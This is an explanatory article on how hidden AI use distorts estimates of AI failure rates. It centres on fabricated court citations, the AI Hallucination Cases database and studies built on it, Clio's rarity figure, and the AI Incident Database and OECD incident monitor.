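# How hidden AI use distorts estimates of AI failure rates in the real world

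## How hidden AI use changes a measured failure rate

An AI failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times people used AI. One of the best-documented failures of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court case or publication that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Many people who use AI at work do not tell the person or body that receives the result. This hidden use distorts both the failure count and the usage count, because observers miss AI failures or blame them on people, and also undercount the uses.

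In an invented example, a court system receives 100,000 filings in a year. AI helped write 30,000 of them, and 600 of those contain at least one fabricated citation, so the true failure rate among AI-assisted filings is 2%. Outsiders can't see those figures, but they can see 90 filings that a public record lists as AI failures and 3,000 filings whose authors disclosed using AI. Researchers who all start from the same 90 failures can then publish very different rates.

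| Denominator | Calculation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| All filings | 90 / 100,000 | 0.09% |
| True AI use | 90 / 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Disclosed AI use | 90 / 3,000 | 3% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the highest figure is 33 times the lowest and none of them is 2%. The 3% comes from dividing the 90 failures in all AI-assisted filings by only the 3,000 uses in filings that disclosed AI, even though it looks the most like an AI failure rate.

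### The ratio rule

Two quantities govern the gap between the measured rate and the true one. The recorded share of failures is the fraction of true AI failures that end up in a given record as AI failures: here 90 of 600, or 0.15. The counted share of use is the fraction of true AI use that an estimate includes in its denominator. For the researcher who relies on disclosure it is 3,000 of 30,000, or 0.10. If F is the number of true failures and U the number of true uses, the true rate is F/U and the measured rate is (0.15 × F)/(0.10 × U). Dividing the measured rate by the true rate cancels F and U and leaves a general rule:

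measured rate / true rate = recorded share of failures / counted share of use

In the example, the ratio is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and 1.5 × 2% gives the 3% in the table. If a researcher knew the true amount of use, the counted share would be 1, the ratio 0.15 and the estimate 0.3%. Dividing by all filings lowers the estimate further, because the denominator then includes 70,000 filings made without AI as well as every AI-assisted one. That makes it 3.33 times the true use, so the ratio is 0.15/3.33 = 0.045 and the estimate is 0.09%.

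Hidden use lowers both the share of failures that are counted and the share of AI uses that are counted, so it can push the measured failure rate up or down, depending on which share it lowers more. A change in disclosure alone can shift the rate substantially. Suppose a court's record lists 90 failures among 3,000 filers who disclosed AI use, a rate of 3%. If the court begins to require disclosure and 20,000 filers disclose AI use, but the record still lists 90 failures, the measured rate drops to 0.45%, although the models and the filers' habits have not changed.

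A complete count of either AI use or failures puts a bound on the true failure rate. If all AI use is counted, the measured rate cannot be higher than the true rate, because recorded failures cannot outnumber actual ones. If every failure is counted but the denominator includes only disclosed use, the measured rate cannot be lower than the true rate. If both counts are incomplete, the measured rate could be too high or too low.

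These bounds assume that everything in the record really is an AI failure. The rule does not account for false positives, meaning cases wrongly flagged as AI use or AI error. If the record also held 30 filings whose errors had nothing to do with AI, the estimate over disclosed use would be 120/3,000, or 4%. False positives can also far outnumber the real failures. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four commercial models 100 Ukrainian legal questions and checked the statutes cited in the 400 answers against a list drawn from real court decisions. The share of citations that appeared to be invented was 15–21% with an early, sparse version of the list, but 0.1–1.1% for the same answers with a much fuller version made ten weeks later. All 54 citations missing from the early list turned out to be real statute articles.

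The measured rate also depends on who discloses. A researcher might try to avoid the mismatch by studying only the 3,000 disclosed filings, which are 10% of the AI-assisted filings, and checking every one. This gives the true overall rate only if disclosers and concealers make errors equally often, so that the study also catches 10% of the failures. If disclosers are more careful and fabricated citations appear in 1% of their filings, the study finds 30 of the 600 failures, or 5%, and reports a rate of 1%, while the 27,000 concealed filings fail at 2.1%. Disclosed filings could also fail more often than concealed ones, for instance if people disclose mainly when AI has written the whole draft.

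### Where concealment enters the fraction

Concealment most directly distorts the estimate of exposure, the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that a raw count of incidents mixes people's readiness to report, the amount of AI use and the frequency of harm per use. Public data on the amount of use rarely exist, so they estimate it from partial sources and give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. In the invented court, the outside observer knows only that AI-assisted filings number between 3,000 and 100,000, a range that falls within that limit, but not by much.

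Someone who notices an error must still decide what caused it. This judgment is called attribution, and when AI use isn't disclosed, it often depends on what the error looks like. Suppose opponents and judges notice 300 of the 600 bad filings, attribute half of those to human carelessness, and write up 90 of the remaining 150 in a form that reaches the public record. The recorded share is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. An error's appearance is a weak guide to its cause because people made similar errors before AI. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a federal court in Puerto Rico discussing a made-up citation in 2009, and older appellate briefs in which mistyped volume numbers led to the wrong page. Each AI error mistaken for a human one also distorts any comparison between the two, because it lowers the AI count and raises the human count.

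Users who hide their AI use also hide which model they used, and models fail at very different rates. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. They note that an audit of published papers cannot show which models produced the fabrications in print. A rate from real-world records is therefore an average over an unknown mixture of models, and it can change when users switch products, even if the products themselves stay the same.

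Errors that users correct before filing can also go unrecorded. Suppose that 3,000 of the 30,000 AI drafts, or 10%, contained a fabricated citation when the model produced them, and that users found and removed the fabrications in 2,400 of them before filing. The other 600 are the failures in the example. Users who hide their AI use have no reason to report the corrections, so court records don't show them. The 2,400 corrected drafts count as failures in a rate per draft but not in a rate per filing.

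### Why a count of failures can rise

A tracker is a public list of AI failures compiled from court decisions, news or submissions. It usually reports a count, not a rate. The count is the amount of AI use multiplied by the true failure rate and by the share of failures that the tracker records. In the invented court, that is 30,000 × 2% × 15% = 90. If the next year's count is 180, a rise in any of the three could explain it.

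| What changed | AI-assisted filings | True failure rate | Recorded share | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 30,000 | 2% | 15% | 90 |
| More use | 60,000 | 2% | 15% | 180 |
| More checking | 30,000 | 2% | 30% | 180 |
| Worse models or less careful users | 30,000 | 4% | 15% | 180 |
| Better models, much more use, somewhat more checking | 90,000 | 1% | 20% | 180 |

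In the last row, the failure rate halves while the count doubles. Real counts are similarly ambiguous. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications or similar errors, 1,264 of them from 2026 alone. This steep rise is consistent with several rows of the table without figures for AI use and for how closely courts check for errors.

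Mengesha and colleagues describe a case outside the legal field in which the number of harmful conversations appears to have risen while the rate fell. They estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but all conversations on these topics rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The estimates rely on figures OpenAI published about its own product, ChatGPT, and on the assumption that other chatbots behave similarly. When the researchers roughly allowed for errors in their inputs, they found a 58.6% probability that use grew while harm per use fell, with most of the remaining probability assigned to "unclassifiable".

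### Laboratory rates and the rates that survive checking

Most published error rates for language models come from laboratory tests in which researchers send a model a fixed set of prompts and check every response. In the invented court, such a test would find that 10% of drafts contain a fabricated citation. The rate among filed documents is that 10% multiplied by the fraction of bad drafts that users fail to catch. Here that fraction is 600 of 3,000, or 0.2, so the rate is 2%.

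The fraction of bad drafts caught before filing depends on the people using the model, not on the model. Suppose lawyers wrote 20,000 of the AI-assisted filings and self-represented litigants wrote 10,000. Both groups used the same model, and 10% of each group's drafts were bad. If lawyers caught 95% of their bad drafts and self-represented litigants caught half, lawyers filed 100 bad documents and the litigants filed 500. Their failure rates would be 0.5% and 5%. Laboratory tests of the model would not reveal this tenfold difference.

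The percentages are made up, but we have good reason to expect a gap of this kind. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers usually have no access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. Lawyers have the tools to check, but some have told courts that they lacked the time. When the filer does not check, the opposing side, law clerks and judges have to, and only then can a failure enter a public record.

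### The Princeton experiment on ChatGPT generations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, of Princeton University, also ran a laboratory test of how often successive ChatGPT models fabricate case citations. They took court filings known to contain AI fabrications and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt was a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman be required to pay court fees, with the facts of her finances. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each the default for free users in its time. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the team checked them all against CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription database.

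A citation counted as fabricated if no such case existed, or if its volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations, and the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 fabricated 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025, a statistically significant increase over GPT-4o (p = 0.001).

These figures are rates per citation, so they must be converted before they can be compared with the 2% of filings in the invented example. If each model answered each prompt once, the average document held about eleven citations. If fabrications were also independent of one another, a rate of 1.23% per citation would put at least one fabrication in about 13% of documents, and a rate of 6.57% would put one in about 53%. Fabrications probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both percentages, but the rate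 per document would still be much higher than the rate per citation. The gap also grows with the number of citations in a document, and Liu and colleagues found that the newer models cited more cases per document.

It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary legal drafting. The prompts came from requests that had already ended in fabrication, which probably makes them harder than average. But a real case cited for something it does not hold was counted as correct, so the researchers call their rates a conservative lower bound. Real users may also write worse prompts than researchers do. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that people without legal training may get more fabrications from the same model because they describe their claims in lay terms and start from popular misconceptions. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture rather than a measurement.

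### Results on models from 2026

The Princeton figures are out of date, because ChatGPT's default model has changed at least twice since GPT-5.1. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported the switch to GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May. According to OpenAI, that model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. This is a substantial improvement, but it is a relative figure for claims in general, so it can't be compared directly with the Princeton figures for fabricated case citations.

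The strongest evidence of progress comes from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which tested 33 models on questions from decided Thai cases and looked up every statute section the models cited from memory. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%, and the worst model, a small one with freely downloadable weights, invented 53%. For the best models, these results make Demir's October 2026 claim that fabrication was not fading with newer models, which rested on the Princeton experiment, look out of date. The results still warrant some caution, because it is easier to avoid inventing statute sections than cases. A guessed section number in a real act may well exist, whereas a case citation has to match a name, a volume and a page.

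Scientific references have proved harder. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the five models first released in 2026 gave a fabricated reference in 35.3% of responses. They had to supply one particular missing reference without web search, so the figure is probably higher than a user with a search tool would see. The choice of denominator matters in laboratory tests too. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models, 10.2% of responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated the reference 21.3% of the time.

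Which of these results applies to a workplace depends on the product people there use. The Princeton team tested free defaults, and its companion article, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, limits its conclusion to free and low-cost models. At the other end of the market, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) announced in November that Enterprise customers could request access to a version configured for legal work. A litigant on a free account and a law firm on an Enterprise plan may both have used "ChatGPT", and if neither says so, the court cannot tell their error rates apart.

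Better models also change the kind of error that remains. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counted a claim as a failure if its source did not exist or did not support it. About 30% of claims failed in the strongest setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, and unsupported content persisted even where the model could look up its sources. Demir gave six mostly inexpensive models a multiple-choice test on what US courts had held. Where Demir had removed the right answer, the models still picked a wrong holding in 38–86% of questions, although "none of these" was an option. A database search exposes an invented case in minutes, but someone has to read the opinion to discover that a real case was cited for something it never held. If errors shift from invented cases to misrepresented real ones, the recorded share of failures will probably fall, and a tracker could overstate how fast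 models are improving.

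## The AI Hallucination Cases database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, runs a database of AI errors in court that journalists, academics and a US federal appeals court have cited. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), he had been telling his students that language models make things up, but had no data on how large the problem was in court, so he began collecting cases.

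Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed AI in more than a passing reference and found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by generative AI. Most of the material is fake case citations, but he also records false quotations, misdescribed holdings and overturned law. He leaves out accusations that no court took up, and does not try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. He makes an exception for some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and describes this as a judgment call.

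Each entry represents one decision, regardless of how many errors the filing contained. In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeal from January 2026, the court could find almost none of the cases cited in a supplemental brief. Charlotin gives it one row, the same as a brief with a single invented case. An entry also doesn't mean that the court punished anyone. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Many of the others ended with a warning.

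### Growth since May 2025

An early post, beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, reported 121 cases in the database. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 around the end of May 2025, after Charlotin had added more than 30 that month. On 10 October 2026, his page listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States. Most entries concern people without lawyers, but in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reported in November that more than 800 involved licensed lawyers.

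| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 129 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total is still climbing steeply, but the pace of additions has been flat since the end of 2025. Courts may no longer be seeing more fabrications each month, judges may have stopped writing at length about a problem that has become routine, or Charlotin may have reached the limit of what he can process. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that he was adding five or six cases a day, up from two or three in September, and that "It's really starting to feel a bit too much." The later average of about five a day is what we would expect if his working time limited the pace, but it doesn't prove that it did.

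### From a filed citation to an entry

A fabricated citation has to pass through several people before it can appear in the database, and most of them have some reason not to mention it. One citation from a Nebraska divorce case is an example.

On 31 July 2025, a lawyer for Jason Regan, the husband in *Prososki v. Regan*, filed an appeal brief that cited "Kennedy v. Kennedy, 27 Neb. App. 510" five times, partly for the rule that a court must explain why cutting a parent's time with a child is in the child's interest. The Nebraska Supreme Court explained that no such decision exists. A real, unpublished *Kennedy v. Kennedy* from the same year has a different citation and does not support the rule. The lawyer submitted a replacement brief the next day to add a missing section but left the citation in. A lawyer who has used AI has little reason to mention it at this stage, because disclosure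 gives the other side a reason to check the work.

Someone then has to look the case up. Here the wife's side did so, as opposing lawyers often do. Judges find some fabrications themselves, but have little time to look for them. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, complained that her busy court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". An opponent who missed a fabrication may find it awkward to bring up later. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from a company that sells software to law firms, describes a 2025 California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*. The court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 for invented citations, but refused to award the other side its legal fees because that side should have caught them.

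An opponent who does notice can tell the court or tell the filer. The wife's lawyer told the court, filing a motion to strike the brief on 26 August with a chart of false citations. Clio recommends considering a private warning first, as a professional courtesy, and describes a lawyer who gave one. The opposing lawyer replied that he would seek sanctions if her accusation proved false. About a week later, he replaced the brief with a corrected version without acknowledging the error. A private warning spares the filer embarrassment and may earn the opponent some goodwill, but the case never reaches Charlotin's database unless a judge later writes about it. Opponents sometimes have a financial reason to tell the court instead. In Illinois, a court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations.

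The judge must then mention the false citation in writing. A judge who is short of time can ignore it and decide the case on other grounds, and a settlement may remove the need to decide anything. The Nebraska court at first overruled the wife's motion to strike. It later moved the appeal to its own docket specifically to deal with the citations, and on 20 March 2026 it struck the husband's brief, dismissed his appeal and referred his lawyer for discipline. A less interested court could have let the matter drop after the first ruling.

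Even a written decision may not settle whether AI was responsible. In one case, the husband's lawyer denied relying on AI and blamed careless copying from Westlaw, a cracked laptop screen and the filing of the wrong draft. The court replied that copying errors might explain a few slightly wrong reporter numbers, but not invented quotations or cases, and it did not believe that he had filed the wrong draft. It still made no finding on AI, because its rules prohibit fictitious authority "whether through generative AI or not". This is a sensible way to decide a case, but it gives courts little reason to investigate whether AI was used, which is what trackers most need to know. A judge has to establish that the citation is false and that the lawyer failed to check it, and the outcome rarely depends on which program, if any, wrote it.

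Finally, Charlotin has to hear about the decision, and he relies partly on tips. Of 50 entries dated 9 to 23 January 2026, ten credit an outside source, and in nine of those it is Jesse Schaefer. Nobody gains much by keeping quiet about a decision at this step, but finding and classifying decisions takes work, and the count could fall if one or two volunteers lost interest.

These losses multiply. If 70% of fabrications made it through each of the five steps after filing, only 17% would end up in the database. The 70% is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real rates. Comparing the database with other trackers can give some idea of how many decisions Charlotin misses, but finding fabrications that nobody noticed would require checking unchallenged filings.

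### Denials and quiet corrections

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how a correction can hide an error without removing it. On 27 January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used generative AI to revise the text, and filed a corrected version. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that he had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. The corrected brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a point about the financial interests of company fiduciaries that the case does not make, and without the quotation marks a text search no longer exposes the error.

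The plaintiffs' lawyer also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court. Will answered that there was "nothing to negotiate or compromise" about false citations. If the defendants had gone to him first, he might have replaced the brief without any judge learning why. Will decided the fee dispute on 2 February but reserved the question of what to do about the AI errors, which she addressed in a separate opinion five months later. Without that second opinion, the errors might have received only a passing reference, which is too little for inclusion in Charlotin's database.

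Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, eventually had to pay $2,500 himself. The court excused the firm because it had a written policy requiring review of AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. So the lawyer knew that AI makes errors and had institutional support.

Other lawyers have concealed AI use after someone noticed the errors. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that fabricated quotations came from a draft he had filed by mistake. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor by hiding his use of AI. The American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the defendants' lawyers in the *Ader* case first denied using unvetted AI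 and later conceded it. A Colorado lawyer found the fabrications in his filing before a hearing, did not alert the court, and then falsely blamed a legal intern. In November 2026, Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reported that Ohio's Supreme Court had indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four AI-invented cases and other misconduct.

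We know about these concealments because they failed. If a lawyer falsely convinces a judge that an intern made the mistake, the court record attributes it to human error, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how common successful denials are.

Courts are somewhat more lenient with lawyers who are honest. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less had she been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in *Lnu v. Blanche*, where it suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months. But this leniency mostly matters to lawyers who are already in trouble. A lawyer whose fabrication has gone unnoticed has to weigh the certain embarrassment of admitting it against the possibility of a somewhat larger penalty later.

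### Why the database cannot rank AI models

The database has a field for the AI tool, but most entries don't name one. In Vaquill's tally of the 587 US lawyer entries, the field reads "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145, while 117 entries (20%) name a product. The share was lower in the 50 entries from January 2026, which include people without lawyers. Of those, 44 read "Implied", three read "Unidentified", and three named a product. "Implied" seems to cover cases in which the court or Charlotin inferred AI use from the errors, and "Unidentified" seems to cover cases in which AI use was clearer but the product was unknown.

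About 57 of the 587 lawyer entries mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 14 mention Claude. Most entries don't name the tool, so these counts don't show that ChatGPT causes four times as many errors in court as Claude. ChatGPT's share of the entries would be about 10% if none of the unnamed tools was ChatGPT, and about 90% if all of them were.

The entries that name a product are also unlikely to be a random sample. A lawyer who denies using AI will not name a product, and one who relied on a tool built for lawyers may be more willing to say so than one who used a free chatbot. Between 30 and 40 entries name legal products such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. These entries show that such tools can be involved in errors, but they are weak evidence of how often the tools fail.

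Even if every entry named the tool used, the database would give only the numerator of a failure rate. It has 57 entries for ChatGPT and 14 for Claude. If ten times as many lawyers used ChatGPT as Claude, the recorded failure rate would be about 2.5 times as high for Claude users as for ChatGPT users. If only twice as many used ChatGPT, the rate for Claude users would be about half as high. An entry that reads "ChatGPT" could refer to any version of it, and Liu and colleagues found a roughly twentyfold difference in fabrication rates between versions.

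### Pfefferkorn's study of 114 lawyer cases

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, used the database to find out which lawyers were submitting these filings. She downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those involving lawyers, paralegals or federal defenders. After removing a duplicate and two cases that really involved people without lawyers, she had 114 cases. She read the court orders, looked up the lawyers in court records where necessary, and classified their firms by size. Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 firms in total, counting two government offices.

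| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Solo and small practices therefore made up 90% of the total. The lawyers at fault represented plaintiffs in 64 cases and defendants in 35, and another 15 cases fitted neither group. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn concluded that the typical case was a solo or small practice using ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff.

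This is a good description of the lawyers in the database. To tell whether small firms make more errors, we would first need to know what share of briefs they file. Solo and small firms accounted for 116 of 127 firms, or 91%, excluding government offices. If they also filed 91% of all briefs, they would turn up in the database no more often per brief than larger firms. If they filed 70%, they would turn up about 4.5 times as often. Pfefferkorn does not give their share of filings, so the 90% could reflect anything from no difference to a large one.

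Differences in how often errors are detected also complicate the comparison. Large firms often face other large firms, which can afford to check every citation, and this would raise the recorded share of large-firm errors. Large firms also have more staff to find errors before filing, which would lower their true failure rate. Detection may also skew the split between plaintiffs and defendants. Defence lawyers who bill by the hour can charge for checking a plaintiff's citations, while a plaintiff's lawyer working for a share of the winnings can't. If this leads defence lawyers to check more often, plaintiffs' lawyers would be over-represented in the database even if both sides made the same number of errors.

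Getting caught once probably also makes a lawyer more likely to be caught again. Five lawyers appear in more than one of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, and together they account for 12 of them. One appeared four times within 30 days. He may have been unusually careless, but judges and opponents who had heard about the first case also had good reason to check his other citations.

I think small firms probably do have a higher failure rate, because they have fewer people to check a draft and less access to paid databases, but the study can't show how much higher. Large firms make these errors too. Clio notes that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, has filed invented citations.

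Pfefferkorn left out people without lawyers, who accounted for another 160 US cases in her download. They made up 58% of the two groups combined, and 60% a year later, when Vaquill counted 885 such entries. A stable split might mean both groups' errors grew at the same pace, but it would also result if courts and opponents had started checking everyone more.

### Clio's figure of one case in 41,000

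Clio used the same database to argue that AI fabrications are "extraordinarily rare". It divided about 955 documented US cases by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 that appear in Docket Alarm, a collection of court records. The result is one documented fabrication per 41,000 cases, or about 0.002%. Across the 200 million or so individual filings in those cases, the rate would be closer to one in 209,000.

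Clio itself points out the two main problems. The numerator includes only fabrications that someone caught, and the denominator includes filings written without AI. Both make the figure lower than the failure rate of AI-assisted filings. If AI helped with filings in 10% of the 40 million cases, the rate would be one in 4,200. If courts also documented only one fabrication in 20, it would be one in 210. These numbers are invented, and researchers have estimated AI use only for some types of filing in a few courts. But plausible assumptions can change Clio's figure by a factor of 200, so a lawyer can learn almost nothing from it about the risk of using AI for a brief.

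The denominator also includes cases that end in default or an early settlement. These may never contain a brief with legal citations, and without one this kind of failure cannot occur. The period also begins in January 2023, when very few lawyers used AI. Vaquill's US lawyer entries include 4 decisions from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. Clio's average therefore combines two years with very few recorded failures and a recent period with many more.

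Clio's worldwide total of about 1,400 cases dates its figures to around the beginning of May 2026, which means that about a million US cases had been filed per month since January 2023. Between early May and 10 October, the number of US entries in the database rose from about 955 to 1,492. If filings continued at the same pace, there were 537 new entries for about 5 million new cases, or one in 9,300. This is more than four times Clio's rate, using the same database and the same type of denominator. The figure is approximate because Charlotin may have added older decisions during those months, but it is closer to current conditions than an average that includes the first months of ChatGPT.

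Clio's figure is still useful for a narrower purpose. A court administrator who wants to know what share of all cases leads to a documented AI problem needs this denominator, preferably for a recent month. But that share is not evidence of how reliably lawyers use AI.

### Entries in which nobody established AI use

Some entries may not be AI failures. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal from May 2023, the court found that a self-represented man had cited authorities that did not exist. It said he might have had help with later submissions, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. Charlotin lists the AI use as implied. He also includes a Manchester incident from the same month that he knows from a report in the *Law Society Gazette*, and notes that it is unclear whether a formal decision exists.

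Two entries from January 2026 raise different doubts. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. The court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a legal research service, and refused to impose sanctions. The database lists Bloomberg Law as the AI tool, but Charlotin's summary of the ruling does not mention an AI feature, so the cause could have been an ordinary mistake in the service's database. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not determine whether the brief contained any fabrications. The entry may well be right, but it relies on Charlotin's own check with PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, which he reports found at least two.

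The error can also be hard to identify even when the AI use is certain. In 2023, a Brazilian lawyer applied to intervene in an election case and attached a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT. The court fined the lawyer for bad faith because such interventions are not allowed in election cases. Charlotin records this as a fabricated submission, although his summary does not mention an invented source.

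Other trackers face the same difficulty. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and could not explain how they got into the brief, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section containing them. As in *Prososki*, the court did not decide where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the research firm Axis Intelligence listed the case in its tracker of AI incidents, with generative AI as the system involved, although its published rules exclude rulings that leave the origin of false citations open. The denial doesn't prove that the lawyer avoided AI, but it does mean that a careful tracker would need a separate category for false citations of unknown origin.

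If all 321 "Implied" entries among Charlotin's US lawyer entries were human errors, 266 entries would remain, so the count would be too high by a factor of 2.2. That is a rough upper limit, and the real excess is probably far smaller, because people seldom invent a whole series of cases, complete with quotations, by accident. We can't put a similar limit on the number of AI fabrications that nobody noticed or reported.

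Mistaken attributions to AI could still distort the trend. The Puerto Rico court that found a made-up citation in 2009 had no reason to suspect a chatbot. A judge who found the same citation today might well mention AI, and Charlotin could then add the case as "Implied". Some of the growth since 2023 may therefore be human errors that courts would not previously have linked to AI.

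## The AI Incident Database and the OECD incident monitor

Charlotin's database relies on judges, who often explain in writing what was wrong with a brief. Few other workplaces have anyone who does this. When AI misleads an accountant or a civil servant, outsiders usually find out only if a journalist reports it. Two large databases collect such news reports from every field. The AI Incident Database is a volunteer project that the engineer Sean McGregor started in 2018. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is an automated service run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries.

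### How news reports become entries

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles about AI failures that they happen to come across, though some use keyword alerts or search for cases. Editors then decide whether the article describes an alleged harm or near miss involving AI, and group reports of the same event under one incident number.

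The OECD monitor draws its entries from news articles and takes no submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Language models then sort the clusters into incidents (where AI has contributed to harm), hazards (where it plausibly could), and irrelevant news. Of 17 entries from the first two days of December 2026, nine were hazards. They included Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity and a talk the Greek prime minister gave to students about deepfakes.

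| Database | Spring 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents | Incident numbers up to 1828 (mid-November) |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | About 19,565 incidents and hazards combined (early December) |

In spring, the OECD monitor had about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but this ratio may overstate the difference in how many failures they had found. The monitor's software compares articles only within a four-day window, so a lawsuit months after an accident can produce a second entry for the same harm. The monitor also includes some articles about a type of harm in general rather than a specific event.

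The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its growth depends on what its editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incidents that the database added from May to July. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton, an editor, had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurred.

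The amount of harm also varies from one numbered incident to the next. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out that a popular chatbot can mislead thousands of people in nearly the same way, and editors have to decide whether that is one incident or thousands. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that used voice-changing software and allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. In Incident 1825, a driverless bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

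### Six filters between a failure and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass to appear in a public incident database. Suppose an insurance clerk secretly asks a chatbot to summarise a claim. The summary includes an exclusion that is not in the policy, so the insurer refuses to pay.

1. Detection: someone notices that the policy contains no such exclusion.
2. Attribution: someone recognises that AI invented it.
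3. Recording: someone writes this down, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who is willing to report it.
5. Capture: the report reaches the database, through a volunteer or the news software.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

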